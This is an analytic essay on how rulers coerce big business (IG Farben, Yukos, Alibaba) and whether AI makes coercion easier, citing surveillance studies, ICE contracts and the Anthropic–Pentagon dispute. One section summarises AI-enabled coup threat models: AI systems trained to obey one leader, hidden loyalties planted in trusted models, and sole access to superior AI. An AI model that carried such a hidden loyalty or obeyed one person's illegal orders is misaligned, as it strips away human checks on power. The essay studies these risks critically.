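The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A firm could often refuse a particular contract, as Buchheim and Scherner say, and Hayes allows that their account may fit smaller businesses. But a large firm couldn't refuse to take part in rearmament as a whole. The regime also needed people who could run factories, and when it put an incompetent commissioner in charge of coal in 1939, he lasted only two years. But his replacement was the head of the Hermann Göring Works, so the coal companies didn't choose their supervisor.

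In *Fascism and Capitalism*, Bauerkämper (2022) finds a broadly similar arrangement in Italy, where Mussolini's government left property in private hands but made producers and bankers serve its political aims.

### IG Farben at Auschwitz

IG Farben controlled Germany's technology for synthetic rubber, and in 1941 it began building a synthetic rubber factory beside the concentration camp at Auschwitz in occupied Poland. The company expected synthetic rubber to be profitable in the long run, but Hayes argues that it would not have built so quickly, or accepted that location, if its leaders hadn't feared losing their monopoly. The regime had set up five competitors in the 1930s when the company was slow to expand its production of artificial fibres.

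That monopoly did little to help IG Farben resist. The firm had built its position with state support, and the state could create a rival or give the technology to someone else. A monopoly gives a firm power over customers who have nowhere else to go, but it also gives the firm more to lose if a government can take that monopoly away.

Fear explains only part of what the company did. Otto Ambros, the director in charge of buna, a synthetic rubber, recommended the site, which had water, coal and good railways nearby. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, supplied prisoners and charged the company three or four Reichsmarks a day for each. From late 1942 the prisoners lived at Monowitz, a camp that the company had helped to set up next to the building site. Guards and foremen beat them, and SS doctors sent those too weak to work to the gas chambers at nearby Birkenau. Estimates of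 the number who died range from about 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the factory never produced any rubber.

Here IG Farben and the state used force together, and neither restrained the other. The company needed labour and the SS wanted income and influence over industry, so both gained from treating the prisoners as disposable. But the owners didn't profit in the end, because the company lost the hundreds of millions of Reichsmarks it had put into the factory.

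An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 of IG Farben's leaders from August 1947. It acquitted all of them of planning aggressive war, so it did not accept that the company had steered Hitler towards conquest. It convicted 13 of plunder, slave labour or both, and sentenced them to between 18 months and eight years in prison. All 13 were free by early 1951.

The judges had to decide whether the directors could have refused to use slave labour. They accepted that the regime forced companies to use foreign workers, and that a director who resisted would have been in serious danger. But they rejected this defence for directors who had gone beyond their orders or acted on their own initiative, and they convicted five men, mainly over Auschwitz. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the whole managing board had cooperated willingly and shared the guilt. Historians have since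 found that companies usually had to apply for concentration camp prisoners, which supports the dissent.

The Allies seized IG Farben in 1945 and split its West German business into several companies in the early 1950s. The largest were BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. IG Farben's shareholders received shares in the successors. Fritz ter Meer, one of the five men convicted of using slave labour, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

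### Russia's loans-for-shares auctions

Russian businessmen had much more power over their government in the mid-1990s than German industrialists ever had over Hitler. In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin's government was short of money, and many Russians expected him to lose the 1996 election to the Communists. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that a group of banks lend to the government and take shares in big state companies as security. If the government didn't repay, the banks could sell the shares.

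In November and December 1995, the government held auctions for shares in a dozen companies, mostly in oil, metals and shipping. The shares were supposed to go to the bank that offered the largest loan, but some of the banks that ran the auctions also won them. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, organised the auction for the oil company Yukos and disqualified a rival group of banks. It won 45% of Yukos for a loan of $159 million, which valued the whole company at about $350 million. By October 2003, investors valued Yukos at more than $30 billion.

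Much of that increase came from higher oil prices and better management. The price in 1995 was also low because a buyer might soon lose everything. The banks could sell the pledged shares only from September 1996, after the presidential election, and a Communist president would probably have cancelled the deals. The bankers therefore needed Yeltsin's approval and had a very strong reason to re-elect him. Yeltsin, in turn, needed their money and television channels.

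Early in 1996 a group of these men, who became known as the oligarchs, agreed to work together to re-elect Yeltsin. Boris Berezovsky had great influence over the main state television channel, and Vladimir Gusinsky owned the leading private one. Yeltsin, whose approval rating had been in single digits, won the second round in July with 54% of the vote. The government didn't repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares, mostly to companies connected to the banks themselves. Potanin became a deputy prime minister and Berezovsky joined the national security council. Berezovsky boasted that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy.

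That was an exaggeration, but this was the Russia that the 1999 state capture survey covered. The oligarchs could get a decree or an official changed. They had no comparable hold over the police, the prosecutors or the security services, though they hired many former officers as guards. They also fell out with one another. In 1997 Potanin won an auction for a telephone company that Gusinsky had expected to get, and Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their television channels to attack the ministers responsible. A financial crisis in 1998 ruined several of the oligarchs' banks.

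### Putin, Khodorkovsky and Yukos

Berezovsky supported the rise of Vladimir Putin, a former head of the security service, who became president in 2000. Putin moved against the television owners within months. In June 2000 police arrested Gusinsky over an alleged fraud and held him for three days. He then signed an agreement to sell his media business to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, in return for a minister's promise that prosecutors would drop the charges. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used his detention to pressure him into the sale. Berezovsky went into exile and lost his influence over television too.

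In July 2000 Putin met 21 leading businessmen at the Kremlin. Accounts of the meeting describe an informal bargain in which he would leave the privatisations of the 1990s alone if they stayed out of politics. No law set out this bargain, so the businessmen couldn't enforce it, and Putin alone decided what counted as politics.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, tested how far a businessman could challenge Putin. By 2003 he was Russia's richest man, and Yukos produced about a fifth of the country's oil. He financed opposition parties, lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes, and discussed selling a large stake to an American oil company. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he complained to Putin about official corruption. On 25 October armed agents arrested him on his plane at an airport in Siberia.

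The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. To collect it, the government auctioned the company's main production business in December 2004. An unknown firm, created only about two weeks earlier, bought it for $9.35 billion. A few days later the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm. Rosneft's chairman was Igor Sechin, one of Putin's closest aides. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison, and Yukos went bankrupt and closed.

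Yukos had used aggressive schemes to avoid tax, as had other Russian oil companies. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had treated the company unfairly but didn't find enough proof of a political motive. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further, concluding that the main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay. The tribunal's conclusion seems more convincing, because a government that only wanted its taxes would not have needed to sell the company's best asset to an unknown buyer.

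In 1996 Yeltsin had been unpopular, in debt and dependent on other people's television channels. By 2003 Putin was popular and controlled all the main channels. The price of Russian oil had more than doubled since 1998, so tax revenue was high and the government didn't need loans from bankers. The oligarchs now depended on the president, because many Russians thought they had stolen their companies, and few people would have objected if a prosecutor had reopened the auctions of 1995.

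The other oligarchs might have protected Khodorkovsky if they had acted together, but each had good reason to stay quiet. Suppose an owner worth $5 billion saw a 30% chance of losing everything if he defended Khodorkovsky publicly, and a 5% chance if he didn't. Speaking out would raise his expected loss by $1.25 billion. The risk might have been worth taking if twenty others were sure to join him, but he couldn't count on that. Russia's business associations protested at first, then largely went along.

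Russia after 2003 resembles an oligarchy in which one ruler protects the fortunes of the other oligarchs, as Suharto did in Indonesia. The owners didn't necessarily become poorer, and Potanin is still one of Russia's richest men. In 2022 the banker Oleg Tinkov criticised the invasion of Ukraine and then sold his stake in his bank to Potanin's company. He says he had to sell, and for about 3% of the stake's real value.

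### Ant and Alibaba

In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, accused China's banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and its regulators of holding back innovation. He controlled Ant Group, whose payment service had about a billion users. Ant was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange stopped the listing the next day. Ma was not seen in public for almost three months.

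The regulators had a real concern. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans but had funded only around 2%, or 43 billion yuan, itself. Other lenders and investors carried the rest of the risk. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of loans they made jointly with banks. If the rules had covered every loan Ant had arranged, Ant would have needed about 645 billion yuan, 15 times what it had put in. But regulators had let Ant prepare its listing for months, so the speech probably explains why they acted when they did.

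In April 2021 China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The fine was 4% of the company's annual sales in China, below the legal maximum of 10%. Merchants gained because they could now use competing platforms. A European or American regulator might have reached a similar decision. But Alibaba accepted the fine at once and thanked the government for its guidance, whereas Google and Meta routinely spend years fighting such penalties in court.

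Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from over 50% to about 6%. By late 2022 Alibaba's shares had lost about four-fifths of their peak value, although a weak economy and new competitors also contributed. The government then became friendlier. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, and a week later Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. Its Qwen models are now among the most important open-weight models.

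In an opinion column, *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, Jagannathan (2026) takes this as evidence that China will restrain its technology firms but never let them lose their global power. "Never" is too strong, because the government had accepted such a large fall in their value. But Beijing clearly wanted to keep Alibaba's engineers and data centres working, as well as the private companies that supply its surveillance systems. It could do without Ma, and once he had given up control of Ant, it had little reason to damage the companies further.

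### Why the early winners lost control

The owners had the most leverage when the ruler still needed them to gain or keep office:

| | When the ruler needed the owners | When they could no longer refuse him | What most of them kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Early 1933, to pay for an election | By 1937–38, after Göring took the ore fields | Their shares, with limits on dividends and investment |
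| Russia | 1996, to re-elect Yeltsin | By 2003–04, after the arrest of Khodorkovsky | Their companies, if they stayed out of politics |
| China | For technology and jobs, but not to hold office | Before the dispute began | Their companies, under closer supervision |

In Germany and Russia, the owners helped to destroy the conditions that had made them powerful. The men at Göring's residence paid for an election that he told them would be the last. A politician who never has to win another election doesn't need campaign donations, so they were giving up their main source of influence. In 1996, Russia's television owners showed how much a friendly channel could help an unpopular president, and Putin later took over their channels. Competitive elections, independent courts and free newspapers can be a nuisance to rich owners, but they also give those owners recourse when the government tries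 to take their companies.

The owners had also accepted gains that the state could take back. Yukos's owners had acquired it in a rigged auction, and IG Farben's markets depended on government orders and permits. Someone who buys a company on the open market, under laws that courts enforce, has a much stronger claim to it than someone who gets it as a favour.

Competition made resistance harder still, because another firm was usually ready to profit from a refusal. In October 1940 IG Farben executives argued for joining a government plan to make aluminium in Norway, partly because they expected the Hermann Göring Works to do it if IG Farben didn't. In Russia, Rosneft got Yukos's oil fields. A market with many firms may therefore not always be safer. Rival suppliers make it harder for one company to dominate a government, but a government can also control companies more easily when it can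 replace any that refuse.

A ruler also gains more from seizing some kinds of business than others. Oil wells produce about as much for a new owner as for the old one. A technology company loses much of its value if its engineers leave, which may help explain why Beijing left Alibaba in private hands. But engineers protect a company only if they are willing and able to leave, and most of Alibaba's stayed when its founder lost power.

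### How much can three famous cases prove?

These cases are a biased sample. Historians have written so much about Hitler's industrialists and Putin's oligarchs because a dictator ended up in control. Alliances in which the would-be dictator failed, or the businessmen stayed in charge, get much less attention. Suppose there had been 40 alliances between big business and a strongman. In 20 the strongman soon lost office, in 10 the businessmen stayed in charge, and in 10 the strongman took control of the businessmen. People who mostly studied the last 10 would conclude that the ruler nearly always wins, even though he won only a quarter of the time.

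Ukraine's experience suggests that the ruler's victory over the oligarchs in Russia was not inevitable. Ukraine also had oligarchs who made their fortunes in the 1990s, but its presidents never gained lasting control of them. Several oligarchs outlasted the presidents they had supported, and one, Petro Poroshenko, became president himself in 2014. Because Ukraine's elections stayed competitive, an oligarch who fell out with one politician could finance another.

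The same bias affects the claim that monopoly feeds fascism. To test it, a researcher would have to compare how often countries with concentrated and less concentrated industries became dictatorships. Looking only at dictatorships and finding big companies in them proves very little, because most industrial countries had big companies.

Three cases would be too few even without this bias. If the ruler and the owners were equally likely to prevail, the ruler would win all three about one time in eight. The Chinese case hardly counts as a test, since the party was never weak enough for Ma to control it.

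The evidence about how rulers won is more reliable than any estimate of how often they win. The 1938 memorandum and the agreement Gusinsky signed record specific threats and the responses to them, however other alliances ended. They show that wealth gives an owner little protection once a ruler controls the police and courts and no longer needs the owner's money.

In all three countries, though, the police and soldiers who enforced the ruler's threats worked for the state and didn't depend on the companies being threatened. Göring didn't need IG Farben's permission to arrest its directors. The East India Company, by contrast, had its own army.

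## Does AI make coercion easier to concentrate?

AI probably makes coercion easier to concentrate, because it lets a small staff watch and sort a very large population. The evidence is fairly good for surveillance and much weaker for physical enforcement, such as making arrests or breaking up a crowd, which people still do almost everywhere. How serious the danger becomes depends on whether machines come to do those jobs too, and on who controls the machines.

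### Orders that people can refuse

Göring and Putin could threaten businessmen because the police obeyed them. Others who tried to seize power couldn't get that obedience. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of mutinous soldiers seized Berlin. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike paralysed the city. He gave up within five days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused, and the coup failed after three days.

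In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on power by doing the work of people who might refuse orders. They see three main dangers. The head of a government or army could deploy AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, which is most likely if one developer is well ahead of its rivals. They are writing about future systems, since no current model could run an army.

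The same reasoning applies to employers. The Colorado miners had some power over the coal companies because the companies could mine little coal without them. A company that could run its mines with machines would have much less reason to negotiate, and if machines could also guard the mines, it wouldn't have to pay for a militia.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people involved matters. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The order gets through about 8% of the time. If obedient machines replace 45 of those people, it gets through about 77% of the time.

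People don't decide independently whether to obey an order, because a soldier is much more willing to refuse when others are refusing too. Copies of an AI model are even less independent, so if an army uses the same model everywhere, every copy will probably respond to an order in much the same way. That model could be a better check than 50 nervous officials if it reliably refused illegal orders, but it would be no check at all if it were trained to obey one man. Whoever trains the model would make the decision that now belongs to the people who receive the order.

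Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, fears that AI and robots could make ordinary people less useful to the state, because a country's military strength would no longer depend on its population. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to take seriously. Modern rifles had the opposite effect. He mentions Japan's samurai, whose swordsmanship counted for little once conscripted peasants had rifles.

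### The Stasi's payroll

East Germany shows how much labour surveillance used to take. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and around 189,000 unofficial informants in a country of 16.4 million people. That was one employee for every 180 residents, or one for every 59 if informants are included.

Even this staff could read only a small part of what people said and wrote. Suppose each resident produced 7,500 words a day of letters, messages and transcribed phone calls. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about a million people. A language model reading the same text would process about 164 billion tokens a day. At the $0.10 per million tokens that Google charged for a cheap model in early 2025, this would cost $16,400 a day, or about $6 million a year.

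The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the words, and a cheap model would misunderstand many of them. But even if the true cost were 50 times higher, most governments could afford it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that state surveillance is much older than AI, but that AI sharply reduces the money and labour it takes.

Surveillance didn't save East Germany's government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting for them didn't shoot. With better software, the Stasi might have identified every marcher and arrested the organisers a week earlier. But once the crowd was in the street, the government needed people willing to fire on it.

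### Revenue without taxpayers

Governments also depend on people for money. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even slow progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any hostile AI. For example, a government funded by AI profits would have less reason to look after its taxpayers, a risk 80,000 Hours has also warned about. Citizens would then lose a source of bargaining power.

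Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare states whose economies run on AI with rentier states, which live off a natural resource such as oil. Many rentier states treat their citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, schools would cost just as much but bring in much less. Drago and Laine apply the same logic to companies, which now invest in people because they need workers and customers.

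No rich country is close to this. In 2024 the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from corporate income taxes. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. If it made that much every quarter for a year and paid the full 21% federal rate, it would owe about $55 billion, or roughly 1% of federal revenue.

The forecast also assumes a lot about the path to full automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt it, for example if angry voters stopped the construction of data centres while their votes still counted. A reader's comment on *The Intelligence Curse* adds that the essays seem to need AI that can do every job but is not itself dangerous, with several owners staying at roughly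 the same level.

### What oil states suggest

Oil offers a partial test of the fiscal argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

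Comparing countries can be misleading, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over from foreign oil companies and kept most of the profits.

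If Andersen and Ross are right, AI profits would free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government taxed AI firms heavily or owned large parts of them. Public ownership, which some people propose as a way to share the gains, could therefore also make the government more independent of the public.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It found its first large oilfield in 1969, after more than 80 years of parliamentary government. It taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the money into a fund worth around $2 trillion. The government normally aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund each year, which covers between a fifth and a quarter of its budget. Norwegians therefore still pay high taxes, and their government still needs them to work.

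Drago and Laine contrast Norway with Congo, but the same reader fairly objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Early institutions probably help, but they don't guarantee that a democracy will last. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades after 1958 while living largely on oil, and then lost its democracy.

Rulers of oil states also spend heavily on their citizens when they fear unrest. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and other benefits, even though its ruler didn't need his subjects' taxes.

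The fiscal argument therefore depends on the argument about force. Suppose a ruler can keep the peace by spending either $1,000 a year per citizen on benefits or $1,500 on police. He will choose benefits because they cost less. If AI cuts the cost of policing to $500, he saves money by repressing people. Oil gave rulers money but did not make soldiers or informants cheaper to replace, so the history of oil states may understate what would happen if AI both enriched rulers and cut the cost of force.

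### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI already helps a government control its people comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined three sets of Chinese data:

- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, from a database that collects events from news reports.
- Almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these with companies that make facial-recognition AI.
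- The software that 7,837 such companies had registered with the government, together with their exports.

First they asked whether unrest leads officials to buy more facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time, and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in the same quarter. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (about 18 events), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and jumped in the quarter after it.

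Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the protests and the purchases. To address this, the economists used the weather to predict unrest, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives officials no other obvious reason to buy cameras. They combined 18 weather measures with one another and with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day, then used a statistical method to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest predicted this way was also followed by more purchases.

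The weather-based estimates are larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but they depend partly on how the data is randomly split. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the main calculation with 100 different splits, the median result was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison. Protests do seem to lead to purchases, but the highest estimates probably overstate the effect.

The researchers also tested whether police AI reduces unrest. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so comparing protest levels between places with a lot of AI and places with little would not show its effect. They looked instead at how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring people out. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where past purchases of police AI were one standard deviation above average,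 the increase was 0.69. The additional AI therefore cut the effect of the weather by a quarter.

This result is less certain than the one about purchases. In the basic version, it passes only a loose statistical test, one that chance alone would pass up to 10% of the time. It passes the usual 5% test once the economists account for local income, population and government revenue together. The effect of the weather fell by more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

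Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a prefecture owns isn't random, and a police chief who buys facial recognition may also be stricter in other ways. The economists checked for this in several ways. AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals didn't reduce unrest, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. They couldn't rule out that better-equipped police also kept more protests out of the news, although the results were similar for different kinds of event, and censors care about some kinds much more than others.

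The finding most relevant to the argument about lost cooperation is that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is direct evidence that software replaced some of the people who used to enforce order, but it doesn't show that the remaining officers had become less able to refuse orders.

The suppliers gained as well. In the two years after its first security contract in a restive area, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, about five of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. The government gets better tools for control and the company gets money and police data, so each has a reason to want the other to succeed.

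Better companies may be more likely to win such contracts, so the economists compared these firms with others whose first contract in a restive area came from a different part of government. The security suppliers produced about ten more products than the others. After the economists adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the gap fell to four and could have been due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the money, which a large enough contract from a hospital could also provide.

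Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end before large language models became common. Unlike facial recognition, which identifies people, language models can read what people write, so they could have a larger effect or run into different problems. No comparable study has yet measured their effect.

### Selling surveillance abroad

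In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 deals to export the technology to 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215.

| Average deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
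| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The main finding is that autocracies and weak democracies import more surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots, would predict. The table shows that they don't import more of it in total. They are especially likely to buy it from China, and in years of unrest they buy more Chinese surveillance AI but don't import more of the other technologies.

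Their democratic institutions also tend to weaken in those years. Three of the four economists warned in the Taipei Times (2024) against concluding that Chinese cameras are the cause. They think a government that wants more control buys surveillance, weakens elections and imports weapons at the same time. The trade data are therefore much better evidence of who wants the technology than of what it does.

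### Palantir, Amazon and American immigration enforcement

Democracies use similar tools. In 2014, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build Investigative Case Management, a system in which agents record cases and search records from other agencies. In April 2025, ICE added about $30 million to Palantir's contract to fund a new system, ImmigrationOS.

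According to ICE's contract documents, ImmigrationOS is meant to help officers choose and prioritise people to arrest, track who has left the country voluntarily, and follow each case from identification to removal. ICE didn't invite other bids, saying that only Palantir could deliver a working version in time. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes a Palantir tool that uses language models to translate and summarise tips from the public.

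According to a 2020 privacy assessment, Amazon's government cloud would host HART, a planned database of fingerprints, faces and iris scans. The system that HART is meant to replace already held records on more than 260 million people. Amazon also promoted its face-recognition software to ICE in 2018, according to emails that campaigners obtained. The emails don't show that ICE bought it.

Some critics go beyond these documents and say that Palantir is building a master database of everyone in the country, which the company denies. Even if the denial is true, linking many agencies' records could give officers much the same ability. Critics also fear that software is in effect deciding whom to deport. The contract shows that ICE wanted help choosing people, but not how often officers overrule the system or how often it is wrong.

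This is ordinary contracting, judged by who gives orders and who pays. ICE decides whom to arrest, and $30 million is less than 1% of what Palantir earns in a year. Refusal is more worrying, because an agency that says only one company can do the work would struggle to replace that company. The company's staff could refuse too. In 2018 hundreds of Amazon employees asked Amazon to stop hosting Palantir's software, but it continued to do so.

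So far the technology has not replaced ICE's officers. The department said in January 2026 that it had hired 12,000 officers and agents in less than a year, which took ICE's total from 10,000 to 22,000. In the Chinese data, police who bought AI hired fewer people. But ICE bought more software and also hired more people, probably because Congress had funded both and the president wanted far more deportations. When software makes each officer more effective, a government can use it to employ fewer officers or to arrest more people.

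### False alarms and frightened officials

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI can give rulers the control they want. A system for identifying dissidents needs a threshold for classifying someone as dangerous. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and make new enemies. If it is high, the system misses real opponents.

The difficulty is worst when opponents are rare. Suppose ten people in a million are planning a revolt and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is planning a revolt. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this.

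If a 99% accurate test produces 10,000 false alarms, a second test that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes would reduce them to about 100. Two tests that use the same data would make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. But a language model that reads each flagged person's messages might provide something like a second test, at a cost the Stasi could not have matched. A brutal enough government might also accept the false alarms, since arresting innocent people frightens everyone else.

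Their point about bad information is harder to answer. People who know that the state is watching hide what they think, and local officials report whatever their superiors want to hear. A ruler who relies on a model trained on such data can believe that everyone is content until discontent breaks into the open. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. This worked for a while, but people also learned from it that the codes were not really about health.

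Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding people the police already suspect. That may be all a government needs to stop a movement with a few known leaders. AI is much less useful when millions of people are angry at once.

### What machines still can't do alone

Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. Many women ignored them, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras could not replace the militias. Governments have long used foreign fighters to reduce the risk that their forces will refuse orders, because men from elsewhere are less likely to have relatives in the crowd.

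Robots could eventually do some of this work, and armed drones already let a few operators kill at a distance. But controlling a city means searching buildings, guarding prisoners and repairing whatever breaks, mostly in places not designed for machines. A plotter would also rely on a system that nobody could fully test in advance, with no loyal soldiers to fall back on if it failed.

Chips are another obstacle. The most advanced ones depend on companies in several countries, including the one Dutch company that makes the machines used to print them. A small dictatorship that wanted to automate its police could lose its supply if a few foreign governments objected. Cutting off supply works slowly, though, because chips that a government already owns keep running for years, and facial recognition doesn't need the newest ones. Dependence on foreign suppliers is also a poor safeguard against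 the United States, whose companies design most AI chips and own much of the world's computing capacity.

Suppliers can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which OpenAI banned the accounts of people who had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a social media monitoring tool. They had also drafted promotional material about sending the tool's results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. ChatGPT had already helped them before the ban, and they could also have turned to an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off once someone has downloaded it.

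Developers can train models to refuse to help with coercion, but a government that trains its own model can leave the refusals out, and one that buys its models can look for a supplier with fewer restrictions.

### Citizens with the same tools

AI can also help people watch their governments. In Brazil, a volunteer project called Serenata de Amor built a program named Rosie, which checks the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress and publicises suspicious ones. Few newspapers could have spared the staff to read every receipt.

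*AI-tocracy* is itself an example of what a small group can do with AI. Four economists and their assistants used a neural network to sort thousands of companies' software by customer and purpose, then matched the companies to public contracts. They learned a good deal about how Chinese police buy surveillance technology without any access to the police.

However, easier analysis helps governments more than citizens, because the police can demand a citizen's phone records and citizens have no such power over the police. Rosie works because Brazil publishes its politicians' expenses, and the economists could do their study because China's finance ministry had put the contracts online. A government that wants to avoid this scrutiny can stop publishing such records.

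## Who has the upper hand between AI firms and the US government?

The US government has won most of its open disputes with AI firms since 2025. It has excluded Anthropic from military contracts, held back new models and claimed a share of Nvidia's sales to China. But a court stopped it from cutting Anthropic off from unrelated business, and Anthropic then raised more money in a stock market listing than any company before it. President Trump has refused to regulate the industry, though some of the largest labs have asked him to.

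### The uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same maximum value. The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports that the military may have used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

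The two sides then fell out over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law did little to limit surveillance. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

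Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That would be a much wider refusal, because a supplier that refuses only two uses can still do most of what an army needs, while one that refuses all weapons development can't. Anthropic's standard commercial terms do ban weapons development, so Michael may have been thinking of contractors who buy Claude like any other business.

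In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked Anthropic to drop its limits, and it refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Losing the contract mattered little, because $200 million was about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's compute, and all three work for the Pentagon. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic could have lost the data centres it runs on. The concentration of cloud computing in a few companies therefore gave the government a way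 to threaten Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | FASCSA, a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
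| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Effect | Permanently blocks this designation and the wider measures | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes but may not use other powers to punish it. Lin blocked the order to federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which removed the threat to the company's compute.

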